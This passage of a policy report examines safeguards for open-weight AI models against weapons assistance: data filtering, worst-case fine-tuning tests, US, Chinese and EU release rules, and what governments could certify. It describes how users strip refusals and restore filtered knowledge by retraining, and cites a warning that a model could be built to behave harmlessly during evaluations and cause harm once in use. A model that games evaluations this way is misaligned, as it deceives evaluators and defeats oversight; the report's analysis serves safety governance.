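Developers might be able to make filtering stronger. *Deep Ignorance* tested training models on deliberately false articles about biological threats, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. Finer filtering looks more promising. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing only the dangerous parts of a document, so that the model loses less harmless material.

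In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and then, at regular intervals during training, made the model worse at predicting some of the documents they had removed. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. With filtering alone, their largest model needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did. With the added suppression, it needed 2.09 million. Someone trying to misuse the model would therefore have to collect roughly twenty novels' worth of text instead of one.

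The advantage over filtering grew from three times in the smallest model to twenty times in the largest, which is encouraging. But the largest had only about 1 billion parameters, and twenty novels' worth of text is not hard to collect. On medical questions, the suppressed model also ended the longest attack no better protected than one with token-level filtering. (The token counts in *DETER* and *Deep Ignorance* are not comparable, because the two teams used different subjects and different measures of recovery.)

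### Moonshot's filtered model

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows what filtering has achieved in a leading model. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its training but kept general programming. The company then measured the effect with an in-house test in which models exploit real software flaws. In Maier's description, the model gets the program's source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

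| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points the new model would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3. On average, the released model would exploit about 81 of 100 such flaws instead of 90 or 91. This doubles the failure rate, but a government could not call it a guarantee.

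The 81% score is also for the model as Moonshot released it. Someone seeking to misuse the model could retrain it on the kind of material Moonshot left out. Nobody has published a test of how much performance this would restore, but 90.5% is a reasonable first guess, since a version trained with that material reached that score.

The effect may have been modest partly because the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the filtering probably did not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. Hacking also draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a filter that removed everything useful for hacking would remove much of the programming ability Moonshot wants to sell. Biology is easier to separate from a model's other uses.

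Filtering biology data can also have little effect. OpenAI roughly halved its use of several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the reduction. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing whole fields of science seems to work better than removing narrow topics, and that the results depend heavily on how the developer filters the data.

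Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The released model met that standard. It scored below DeepSeek's open model, which the unfiltered version would have beaten, and Moonshot says it also remains behind the best closed models. But the standard loosens every time a competitor releases a better model, a flaw that Özcan and colleagues criticised in OpenAI's test.

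### Testing a model at its worst

Users can undo both refusals and filtering, so a government needs to know what a model can do without them. A worst-case fine-tuning test measures this. The clearest public example is still OpenAI's test, in which the retrained gpt-oss stayed below the company's "High" level of risk.

OpenAI imagined a misuser who had expert engineers, specialist data and at least $1 million worth of computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The testers removed the model's refusals and then used the company's best training methods to make it better at biology and hacking. They compared it with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and, in biology, with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

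In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally better than the open models, though often only slightly. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model.

Retraining hardly improved its hacking. Like o3, the model could not complete any of five attacks on simulated networks without hints.

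OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so it underestimated how much they could already help misusers and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But it also did not try giving gpt-oss the biology documents it had filtered out, which might have made the model more dangerous.

The findings are now a poor guide to open models in general. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI saw Kimi K3 complete an attack on a simulated network, although not one that OpenAI had used. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 in biology, which would put it well ahead of o3. A month before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating another of its hosted models, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" for biology. It warned that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. Some open models probably have by now, but we can't easily be sure without a worst-case test.

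### Whether other developers publish such tests

Safety researchers broadly agree that developers should run these tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes malicious retraining in any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls the tests a necessary step before release and recommends giving auditors full access to the weights. It also recommends that developers test other changes that users make, such as compressing a model or merging it with another.

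Few developers appear to report a worst-case fine-tuning test before releasing a model's weights. Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model except gpt-oss whose developer had done so. That would mean DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had not, although the survey mostly covers models from 2025. Any of the three may have published a test since, or run one privately, but a government cannot cite results it has not seen. Moonshot's comparison of its model with and without filtering is useful evidence about filtering, but not a worst-case test.

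Moonshot left some time for outside checks. It offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, so for 12 days it could still have decided to withhold them. A government could use such a delay to run its own worst-case test if the developer handed over the weights early, though 12 days might be too short. OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss to allow more safety testing.

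### What a state could claim, and for how long

A state that has to show it took reasonable care should treat a model's trained refusals as almost no protection. They may deter a casual user, but they protect against a weapon-maker only until someone uploads a copy with the refusals removed, which can happen almost immediately.

Filtering biology data from training is better evidence that safeguards can last. Its effect survives ordinary adaptation, so most derivative models would probably still lack the dangerous knowledge, and it hinders novices who cannot retrain a model. But one skilled person could restore the knowledge and upload the result for novices to download. A state could therefore rely on filtering only until such a version appears, and it would have to sample derivative models to find out whether one had. Even this limited claim needs caution, because Bengio and colleagues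 regard the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open models as a key gap in the evidence. For cyberattacks, Moonshot's results give a state little reason to rely on filtering.

A state's case for promoting an open-weight model is strongest if the model gave little dangerous help even after testers fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could, because that case does not depend on any safeguard surviving. The state would have to give the date of the test, the testers' budget and the methods they tried. The result holds only until someone finds a better way to use or retrain the model, and nobody has measured how long that usually takes. Testing again every year and after any major advance would be a sensible minimum.

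If the retrained model gives serious help with weapons, no current safeguard would justify claiming that its weights are safe to publish. The state would have to prevent their publication or admit that it was relying on something other than the model's safeguards.

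## Whether national safety rules reach open-weight releases

A worst-case test can show that a model is too dangerous to publish, but it makes little difference unless someone is required to run it and someone can act on the result. European law requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce the risks, including the risk of weapons assistance. The Chinese government can stop almost any release in practice, but it has proposed export rules that would automatically approve open-source releases. The US government reviews leading models before release if their developers submit them voluntarily, and it has told companies that open-weight models are exempt.

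These choices show how each government weighs promoting open models against preventing weapons assistance, but only where a stricter rule would have worked. Otherwise, a government may exempt open models because it cannot control them rather than because it wants more of them.

### The American review

The federal review goes back to an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published as *Executive Order 14409* (2026) in the Federal Register. It has four steps:

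- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides how good at cyber operations a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind this threshold are classified.
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building passes the threshold.
- If the model passes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
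- The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

Developers take part voluntarily, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to justify requiring a licence to develop, publish or release a model.

The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide an amateur through making a toxin but was poor at hacking would fall below it, whether hosted or open-weight. Including open-weight models in the review would therefore do little about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons unless the government also widened the tests to cover them.

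The order does not mention open weights. The exemption for open-weight models emerged on 4 August, when White House officials showed the framework to more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that two people with knowledge of the meeting said the government would not ask to test these models for the time being. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering American companies' models, while MacCarthy thinks it would include Chinese ones. The difference hardly matters in practice, because a Chinese company is unlikely to voluntarily give the NSA an unreleased model.

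The exemption may be temporary. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that open-weight models might have to undergo review later if their capabilities made a breakthrough. Outsiders cannot check the exact terms because the White House has not published the framework. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that open-source developers were mostly absent from the August preview. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

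Although the review is voluntary, being exempt from it still benefits developers. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. Five Democratic senators complained that companies needed clear rules instead of changing instructions. Developers of open-weight models have so far avoided both the review and most of this pressure.

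The White House accord of September 2026 does not appear to have the same gap. Mascellino describes it as applying to companies that train and deploy frontier models, with no exception for open ones. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, signed it. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House said on 3 December that the six signatories would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. But Amazon did not sign, so the accord does not cover Ergo. The accord also gives no official the power to forbid a release.

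### California's law

In the United States, the clearest duties come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so it covers publishing a model's weights.

The law requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and, when it deploys a new model, a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. It defines those risks to include expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law comes much closer to the treaty promises than Trump's order does.

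But the law mainly requires disclosure. The developer sets its own danger threshold and chooses its own tests, and nobody has to approve the release. A company that released a dangerous model and described the danger honestly might still comply with it. Smaller developers do not have to publish a framework or a summary of catastrophic risks, even if they train a model above the computing limit.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The federal government has tried to weaken such state laws instead of copying them. Gao reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it found too burdensome, and that the administration considered using federal funding to press states to drop them.

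### Published material under export law

American export rules stop applying to most technology and software once the owner has published it. Posting a file on a public website without restrictions on sharing counts as publishing it. A company may need a licence to send unpublished weights to a laboratory abroad, but if it posts them on Hugging Face, anyone can send them on without a licence.

The Commerce Department has made exceptions to this rule. It still controls some published encryption software, as well as computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The gun files are a useful precedent because they show the department can treat a file as dangerous even after someone has posted it online. The department has made no such exception for model weights.

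President Biden's Commerce Department was the first to propose export controls on model weights, in January 2025. The controls covered only certain advanced closed-weight models, according to the Chinese translation of the rule in CCID's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025). That May, under President Trump, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Both administrations therefore left open weights outside export controls.

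The exemption for published material does not cover weights that a developer has not yet published, so the Commerce Department could probably tell the developer that it needs a licence to export a particular model. Whether the department could use this power to prevent publication is untested. The developer would probably argue that the government was restricting speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Weights are harder to defend as speech because people cannot read them as they read code, but no court appears to have decided whether they are protected.

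Export law also bars Americans from knowingly supporting a foreign chemical or biological weapons programme, even with material that needs no licence. This ban would apply to a developer who helped a weapons laboratory adapt a public model, but not to one who only published the model.

### The June directive

The order against Anthropic's hosted models shows how far Washington can go when it wants to stop a model. The Commerce Department issued the directive on 12 June, ten days after Trump had disclaimed compulsory licensing. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), officials cited a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. The directive was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it.

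One possible way around the safeguards on these hosted models was enough to cut off every foreign user. Yet the federal government does not ask for a test of open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. Part of this difference is justified, because Mythos 5 was much better at hacking than any open model at the time, so getting past its safeguards gave an attacker more. But that gap in capability is a reason to apply the same threshold to every model, and a test would show which open models were below it.

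The directive worked only because Anthropic still held the weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser think it also led foreign customers to see American hosted models as unreliable. Two days after the directive, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise probably had other causes, such as price. Still, treating hosted models strictly while exempting open ones gives customers another reason to choose models that no provider can monitor.

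### The summer debate about Chinese models

In July 2026 senior American officials threatened to restrict some open-weight developers, but mainly over intellectual property. Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Neither statement mentioned weapons in the parts Uren quotes.

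The Entity List is a poor tool for preventing misuse. Adding Moonshot to it would make it harder for the company to buy chips, because American companies need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to listed companies. It would not stop anyone, including Americans, from downloading Kimi. Treasury sanctions could go further and deter American firms from dealing with Moonshot, but the weights would remain available.

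Uren opposes a ban because American companies have good uses for these models. He also cites two American AI specialists who doubt that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. But he expects the present freedom to end, because he thinks more capable open models will eventually let criminals carry out attacks like the one OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face.

MacCarthy thinks the industry's campaign against a ban was too successful, because open models also avoided safety review. No general ban on Chinese open models appears to have followed by early December.

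### What Chinese developers must do now

A Chinese company must pass a security assessment and register its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a generative AI service to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025, which they regard as proof that a country can require checks before deployment and still develop AI quickly.

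However, these rules apply to public services in mainland China. It is unclear whether uploading weights to a foreign website counts as such a service, although most leading developers also run a chatbot in China and must register it. The registration process also may not reveal weapons risk. Webster describes China's rules for hosted AI as especially well developed on political censorship and monitoring, and a model could meet those requirements and still answer dangerous questions about chemistry.

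The Chinese government has looked for ways to control more capable models. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. The options went as far as a ban on public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), by the think tank CNAS. Nine days after the Reuters report, Xi gave his speech in favour of open source, in which he also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Moonshot later published Kimi K3. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, Beijing may misjudge which models to restrict.

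### The draft export catalogue

The draft of 16 October would add 40 technologies, including the 23 in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Exporters need a licence to send restricted technologies abroad and may not send prohibited ones.

The draft would prohibit exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists two other prohibited categories: core large models trained on key sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. The draft would restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws and of some large models that the newspaper's source calls "important".

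The export rules are much looser for open source. The ministry explained in Xie and Huang (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that developers who publish AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, so they could export it almost as soon as they reported the export. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would need no licence.

The draft would give officials the most time to examine a transfer to one known customer and the least time to examine a release to everyone, which could produce odd results. If a bank in Jakarta wants to run a Chinese company's restricted model on its own computers, the company needs an export licence to install it there. But if the company publishes the weights for the whole world, it gets a licence automatically, and the bank can download the model itself.

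Automatic licensing would still tell the ministry which release was coming, and officials could still telephone the developer. The draft presumably does not allow anyone to open-source a prohibited technology, such as a dedicated malicious-code generator, although the ministry's explanation does not settle this. It is less clear how the ministry would classify a general model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which finds and exploits software flaws but mostly does other work.

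#### Whether the draft covers weapons assistance

The draft directly covers one kind of weapons assistance, help with cyberattacks. The ministry worries that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, a concern similar to the one behind Resolution 1540. But biological, chemical and nuclear weapons do not appear in any of the AI categories that the ministry and the press have described.

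The closest provision is in the biomedical part. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for genetically modifying dangerous microorganisms and of methods for enhancing their traits by growing them through many generations. Someone could use this know-how to make a biological weapon. The published descriptions do not specify whether releasing a general AI model that can explain such methods would count as exporting them.

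The catalogue does not appear to be final, since there was no public sign of a finished version by early December. Phoenix's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) explains that exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until the ministries adopt a final version. Registration gives officials information but not a formal veto. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during this period, but it is unclear whether the release required registration.

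#### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most direct statement about AI and weapons is in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which developers do not have to follow. The first version, from September 2024, recommends keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. The second version, a year later, warns that extremists and terrorists could design and make such weapons using a model's knowledge combined with its ability to search for more.

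Both points fit what *Deep Ignorance* found about filtering and its main weakness, so the Chinese officials and experts behind the framework evidently understood the problem. But developers can ignore the framework without penalty, and as far as the ministry has explained, the draft catalogue would not require them to follow it to get an automatic licence.

### European rules and the open-source exemption

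The main rules for Mistral's models come from the European Union's AI Act. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties also apply to foreign developers that release models in the EU, including by direct download.

The EU AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and from giving technical information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. European lawmakers justified the exemption on the grounds that open source contributes to research and innovation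 and is transparent.

Public inspection usually makes ordinary software more secure, as the Centre for Future Generations points out, but it does not protect a model's safeguards.

#### Why the exemption ends

The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", roughly one with capabilities so advanced that it could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. In the preamble, lawmakers list lower barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks. They also note that making an open-source model comply may be harder after its release.

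The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the limit. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The EU therefore treats open models more lightly only while they are less capable. The Act is closer than the other two governments' rules to the tiers that Özcan and colleagues propose, but it has no tier in which only approved researchers can download a model.

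#### The Code of Practice

Developers can show they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories with systemic-risk models must always consider four dangers, including help with serious cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

Under the Code, the developer sets its own danger threshold. It defines levels of risk, decides in advance which are acceptable, and releases the model only if testing shows that the risk is acceptable. The tests should try to draw out what realistic misusers could achieve, and fine-tuning is one suggested method. Safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them by retraining, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model. Since no current safeguard for open weights reliably does that, a signatory with a dangerous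 model would struggle to justify publishing it.

Another gap in the Code is that signatories do not have to protect a model against theft if a more capable model's weights are already public. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead. But it means that a more capable open release from any country, including China, can relieve European developers of this duty.

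#### How the rules apply to Mistral

Mistral signed the Code in 2025. Whether its largest open models count as systemic-risk models depends on how much computing was used to train them. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters the model uses per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Mistral Large 3 uses about 41 billion parameters per token, so it would pass the threshold of 10^25 calculations after about 41 trillion tokens. Mistral does not appear to have published how many tokens it used.

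Large 4 is bigger and may well have passed the limit. If so, Mistral had to assess how much the model could help with weapons before publishing the weights in October 2026. The Code requires Mistral to publish only a summary of the results, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The French public may therefore know less about Mistral's weapons tests than the Commission does.

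France has little formal role in supervising general-purpose models, because the Commission's AI Office does that. This reduces the conflict of interest France has as Mistral's shareholder and customer. The Act excludes AI that is exclusively for military or defence purposes, so it would not cover a system Mistral built only for the French armed forces. It still covers a published model that the armed forces also use.

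#### Two weaknesses for open weights

The Commission does not approve models before release. Under the Code, a company sends its full safety report by the time it puts the model on the market, or in some cases slightly later. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong for a hosted model, but once an open model is published, an order removes only the official copy. Protection then depends on the developer's fear of a fine and its own decision before release.

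The EU AI Act places no developer duties on most people who modify a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally take on those duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing refusals from a model that took 10^25 calculations to train uses a tiny fraction of that, so the person who uploads the altered version usually has none of these duties. The original developer does have to consider such changes in advance.

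### The three sets of rules compared

| | United States | China | France and the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required before publishing weights | No federal safety test; California requires disclosure from large developers | Assessment of public AI services in China; temporary registration of listed exports | Testing and risk reduction for systemic-risk models; limited disclosure for others |
| Who can stop a release | Unclear; perhaps the Commerce Department through export law | The government, by legal or informal means | The Commission, though often only after release |
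| Main exemptions | Open-weight models in the federal review; most published material in export law | Technology already public; automatic licences for open source in the draft | Some documentation duties for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Weapons assistance | Cyber only in the federal review; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear in California's law | Cyber in the draft; nuclear, biological and chemical only in guidance | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber in the Code |
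| Status in early December 2026 | Federal framework unpublished; California's law in force | Catalogue still a draft, as far as is known | In force, with Commission enforcement since August |

### Promotion or what the law can enforce

The clearest evidence that promotion shaped an exemption comes from China, where the commerce ministry presented the draft's automatic licences for open source as a way to encourage openness and cooperation. It gave separate security reasons for controlling malicious code. The evidence in the United States is indirect. MacCarthy attributes the exemption there partly to lobbying, and the White House has not published its reasons.

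Others think the rules reflect what governments can enforce. The AI journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. This is a good explanation for why the US and China mostly leave already public technology out of export controls. Requiring a licence for files that anyone can download would burden universities and barely slow a weapon-maker.

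But it does not explain exemptions that apply before publication, while the developer still controls the weights. Amazon could have given the NSA access to Ergo for 30 days as easily as OpenAI could give the agency access to GPT-5.6. The European rules show that a legislature can place duties on the same kind of release. The difficulty of enforcing American law against an uncooperative developer in Beijing does not justify exempting a developer in Seattle.

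A more practical defence of the American exemption is that officials may have seen little point in reviewing open models, which Dahlkamp and colleagues describe as less capable than the best American hosted ones. Small developers would also benefit from knowing that they need not ask about a secret threshold. But a model below the threshold would not be a covered frontier model anyway, so a permanent exemption would matter mainly for an open model capable enough to exceed it, which is when a review would be most useful.

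The exemption therefore looks more like a decision to favour promoting open-weight models than a limit on what the government could do, at least for cyberattacks. Washington has not had to make that choice for biological and chemical weapons, because its review has no threshold for them. This weakens any American claim of due diligence, since officials have recognised the danger and could at least ask for a test.

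China's position is harder to infer from its rules, because the government can stop a release even if the catalogue allows it. Automatic licences make promotion the default, but Beijing can use its informal power to put prevention first in a particular case. Outsiders would learn little about how it made that decision.

On paper, the EU puts preventing weapons assistance ahead of promoting open-weight AI for the most capable models. France accepted those rules after lobbying against stricter ones, but neither France nor the EU has yet had to show publicly that it would block an important Mistral release. The US will face the equivalent decision when an American open-weight model passes the NSA's threshold. The present exemption will look like a judgement about today's models if officials extend the review to that model before publication, but it will be hard to explain as anything but a preference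 for promotion if they let the developer publish without a test.

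## What a government could certify and who could check it

A government can certify only what it has evidence for, and much of that evidence depends on which tests its release rules require. It also has to decide how much to claim, since a modest claim is easier to support but does less to reassure a suspicious rival. The table ranks five possible claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who could check it | What would defeat it |
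|---|---|---|---|
| The state gave no weapons help itself | Its grants, contracts and instructions to developers | National auditors, parliaments and courts; foreigners only if the state opens its files | A record of deliberate help, or of support that continued after a specific warning |
| Every model it backed had a test before release | A list of the models, with dated test reports | An outside auditor who can see the reports | One untested release |
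| Those models stayed below a danger threshold in worst-case fine-tuning tests | The threshold, and the testers' methods, budget and results | Any state with enough expertise and computing power | A team that retrains the same weights and gets past the threshold |
| No derivative in its territory gives weapons assistance | Tests of every derivative, or of a large random sample | Any competent tester for public derivatives; nobody for private ones | One dangerous derivative |
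| Nobody uses a derivative for weapons assistance | Knowledge of what people do on private computers | Nobody | One user |

Foreigners can sometimes check a stronger claim more easily than a weaker one, because they can download and test a published model but cannot read another government's files.

### The state's own conduct

To certify that it gave no weapons help itself, a government would have to disclose whom it paid, what it asked developers to do and how it responded to warnings. The United States could publish its grant agreement with Ai2 and the correspondence between officials and researchers, which would be fairly persuasive for a civilian science project. France would find this harder because Mistral's defence contract covers the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission, which presumably keep much of their work with the company secret. In China, an official can influence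 a developer with a phone call, so even complete files might omit the most important evidence.

The claim also offers little reassurance. A government could truthfully make it after letting a company publish a model that could guide an amateur through making a toxin, as long as no official had helped.

### A test for every backed model

A government that certifies that every model it backed was tested has to define backing. If only funding counts, the American list is short, mainly Ai2's models. If praise also counts, the list includes almost every American open-weight model, and the US government could not certify that all of them were tested because the federal review exempts them. France could cite the tests that EU law requires for Mistral's largest models. China could list Zhipu's models, but it is unclear whether its assessments cover weapons assistance.

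The government also has to show that the tested model is the one people can download. A standard program can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters, from the published files. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters even one weight. If the test report includes the fingerprint, anyone can confirm that the developer did not switch models after the test.

Officials could also prove that the test came before the release by giving a sealed copy of the report to a foreign institute, which would open it once the model was out. This would be a form of demonstrative verification, which needs no treaty.

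An auditor could confirm all of this and still learn little about how dangerous a model is. The government's claim that a developer tested its model would be true even if the developer had only asked it ten easy chemistry questions.

### A worst-case result

A certificate that the models stayed below a danger threshold in worst-case fine-tuning tests is worth much more, because it depends on what the testers found. None of the three governments appears able to issue one for today's leading open models. The best-known public example of such testing is OpenAI's August 2025 test of gpt-oss.

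CAISI's published work does not fill the gap. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it tested the model only with its trained refusals in place. It described its safeguard results as a lower bound, since they measured only what a user could get by asking.

A rival state could disprove a worst-case certificate by retraining the same weights into a dangerous model. This makes the certificate more credible, because a government that issued a false one would risk public embarrassment. But the rival might not want to publish its proof, because it could amount to instructions. It could instead inform the other government privately, for example through the channel that the United States and China agreed to set up for AI incidents.

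The certificate would also need a date and a deadline for a new test, because methods of retraining improve.

Hopkins warns that a hostile state could also deliberately build a model that gives harmless answers during CAISI's tests and causes serious harm once in use. Retraining the model as part of the test might expose the deception, but evaluators could not rely on that.

### Testing without the owner's permission

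Foreign governments can check open-weight models more easily than hosted ones, an advantage that critics of open-weight models often overlook. To check a hosted model thoroughly, a foreign government needs the provider's cooperation. It can send questions as a customer, but the provider may close the government's account or change the model without notice. Filters also hide what the model could do without them. When CAISI measured the abilities of American hosted models, it used versions with the filters switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get.

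A foreign government can test published weights without anyone's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers rather than through Zhipu's service. It first reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Chinese evaluators could do the same with Amazon's Ergo and retrain it as someone trying to misuse it would.

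This is much harder with a hosted model, as the tests of Kimi K3 show. UK AISI and CAISI assessed K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, and could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted it. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and this estimate was less certain than their estimates for other models. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, Maier pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it published the weights.

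In most arms control, getting access is one of the hardest parts of an inspection. With open weights, every state has access to the original model, but only when everyone else does, so an inspector who finds a serious danger is too late to stop the release. Inspectors also see only what people have made public. They can't see a derivative kept on a private computer or what people do with it.

### How many derivatives would testers need to check?

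A government that wanted to certify the derivatives in its territory could not test all of them, so it would probably test a random sample. Suppose its hosting sites list 100,000 derivatives, about as many as people had made from Qwen by early 2026. Testers choose 300 at random, and all 300 derivatives pass.

If 1,000 of the 100,000 derivatives were unsafe, each one chosen would have a 99% chance of being safe. The chance that all 300 were safe would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1,000 derivatives are unsafe, but they cannot rule out several hundred. If only ten were unsafe, all 300 would pass about 97% of the time.

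To rule out as many as ten unsafe models, the testers need a sample large enough to miss all ten only 5% of the time. The chance that a sample of *n* misses all ten is approximately (1 − *n*/100,000)^10, which equals 0.05 when *n* is about 26,000. The table gives the number of tests needed for other limits, and the number needed if a test catches an unsafe model only 80% of the time.

| Number of unsafe derivatives to rule out | Tests needed if the test never misses | Tests needed if it catches 80% |
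|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 300 | 370 |
| 100 or more | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| 10 or more | 26,000 | 32,000 |
| Even one | 95,000 | Impossible with one test per model |

These figures assume that the list includes every derivative, that testers choose from it at random and that nobody adds new derivatives during testing. In practice the list keeps growing. A later count put Qwen's public derivatives above 200,000, and ruling out ten unsafe ones among that many would take about 52,000 tests.

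The government would also have to define "unsafe" carefully. If it covered any model without refusals, the sample would almost certainly fail, since Hugging Face hosts thousands of such models. If 2,000 of the 100,000 models were like this, a sample of 300 would include at least one 99.8% of the time. A useful definition would count only models that give serious help with a weapon, but testing for that takes much longer.

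Cost is another obstacle. At an assumed $1,000 per test, 300 tests would cost $300,000 and 26,000 would cost $26 million. A worst-case fine-tuning test costs far more than $1,000, so a government could not run one on every model in a large sample.

A government would usually do better to spend its testing money on a thorough worst-case test of the original model, because that test estimates what people could turn the model into. Testers could then look for the most suspicious derivatives, such as those trained on virology or merged with a specialised biology model. This search would be more likely than random sampling to find a dangerous model, but it would not support a statistical statement about the other derivatives.

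Where models are hosted also limits what a government could certify. Many public derivatives of Chinese models are on Hugging Face, an American company, so the US government has more power over them than the Chinese government does. China could inspect ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site. Neither government could draw a random sample from private computers, because nobody has a list of what is on them.

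### Whether anyone uses one for a weapon

No government could honestly certify that nobody uses a derivative for weapons assistance, because it cannot see what people run on private computers.

A government could instead certify that it knows of no such use and explain how it checks. The evidence might include police investigations, reports of suspicious DNA orders and the work of intelligence agencies. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith proposes that the United States monitor public and hidden online forums for signs that people are working together on dangerous biological models. He would allow the United States to exchange this intelligence with China, since both countries face the risk.

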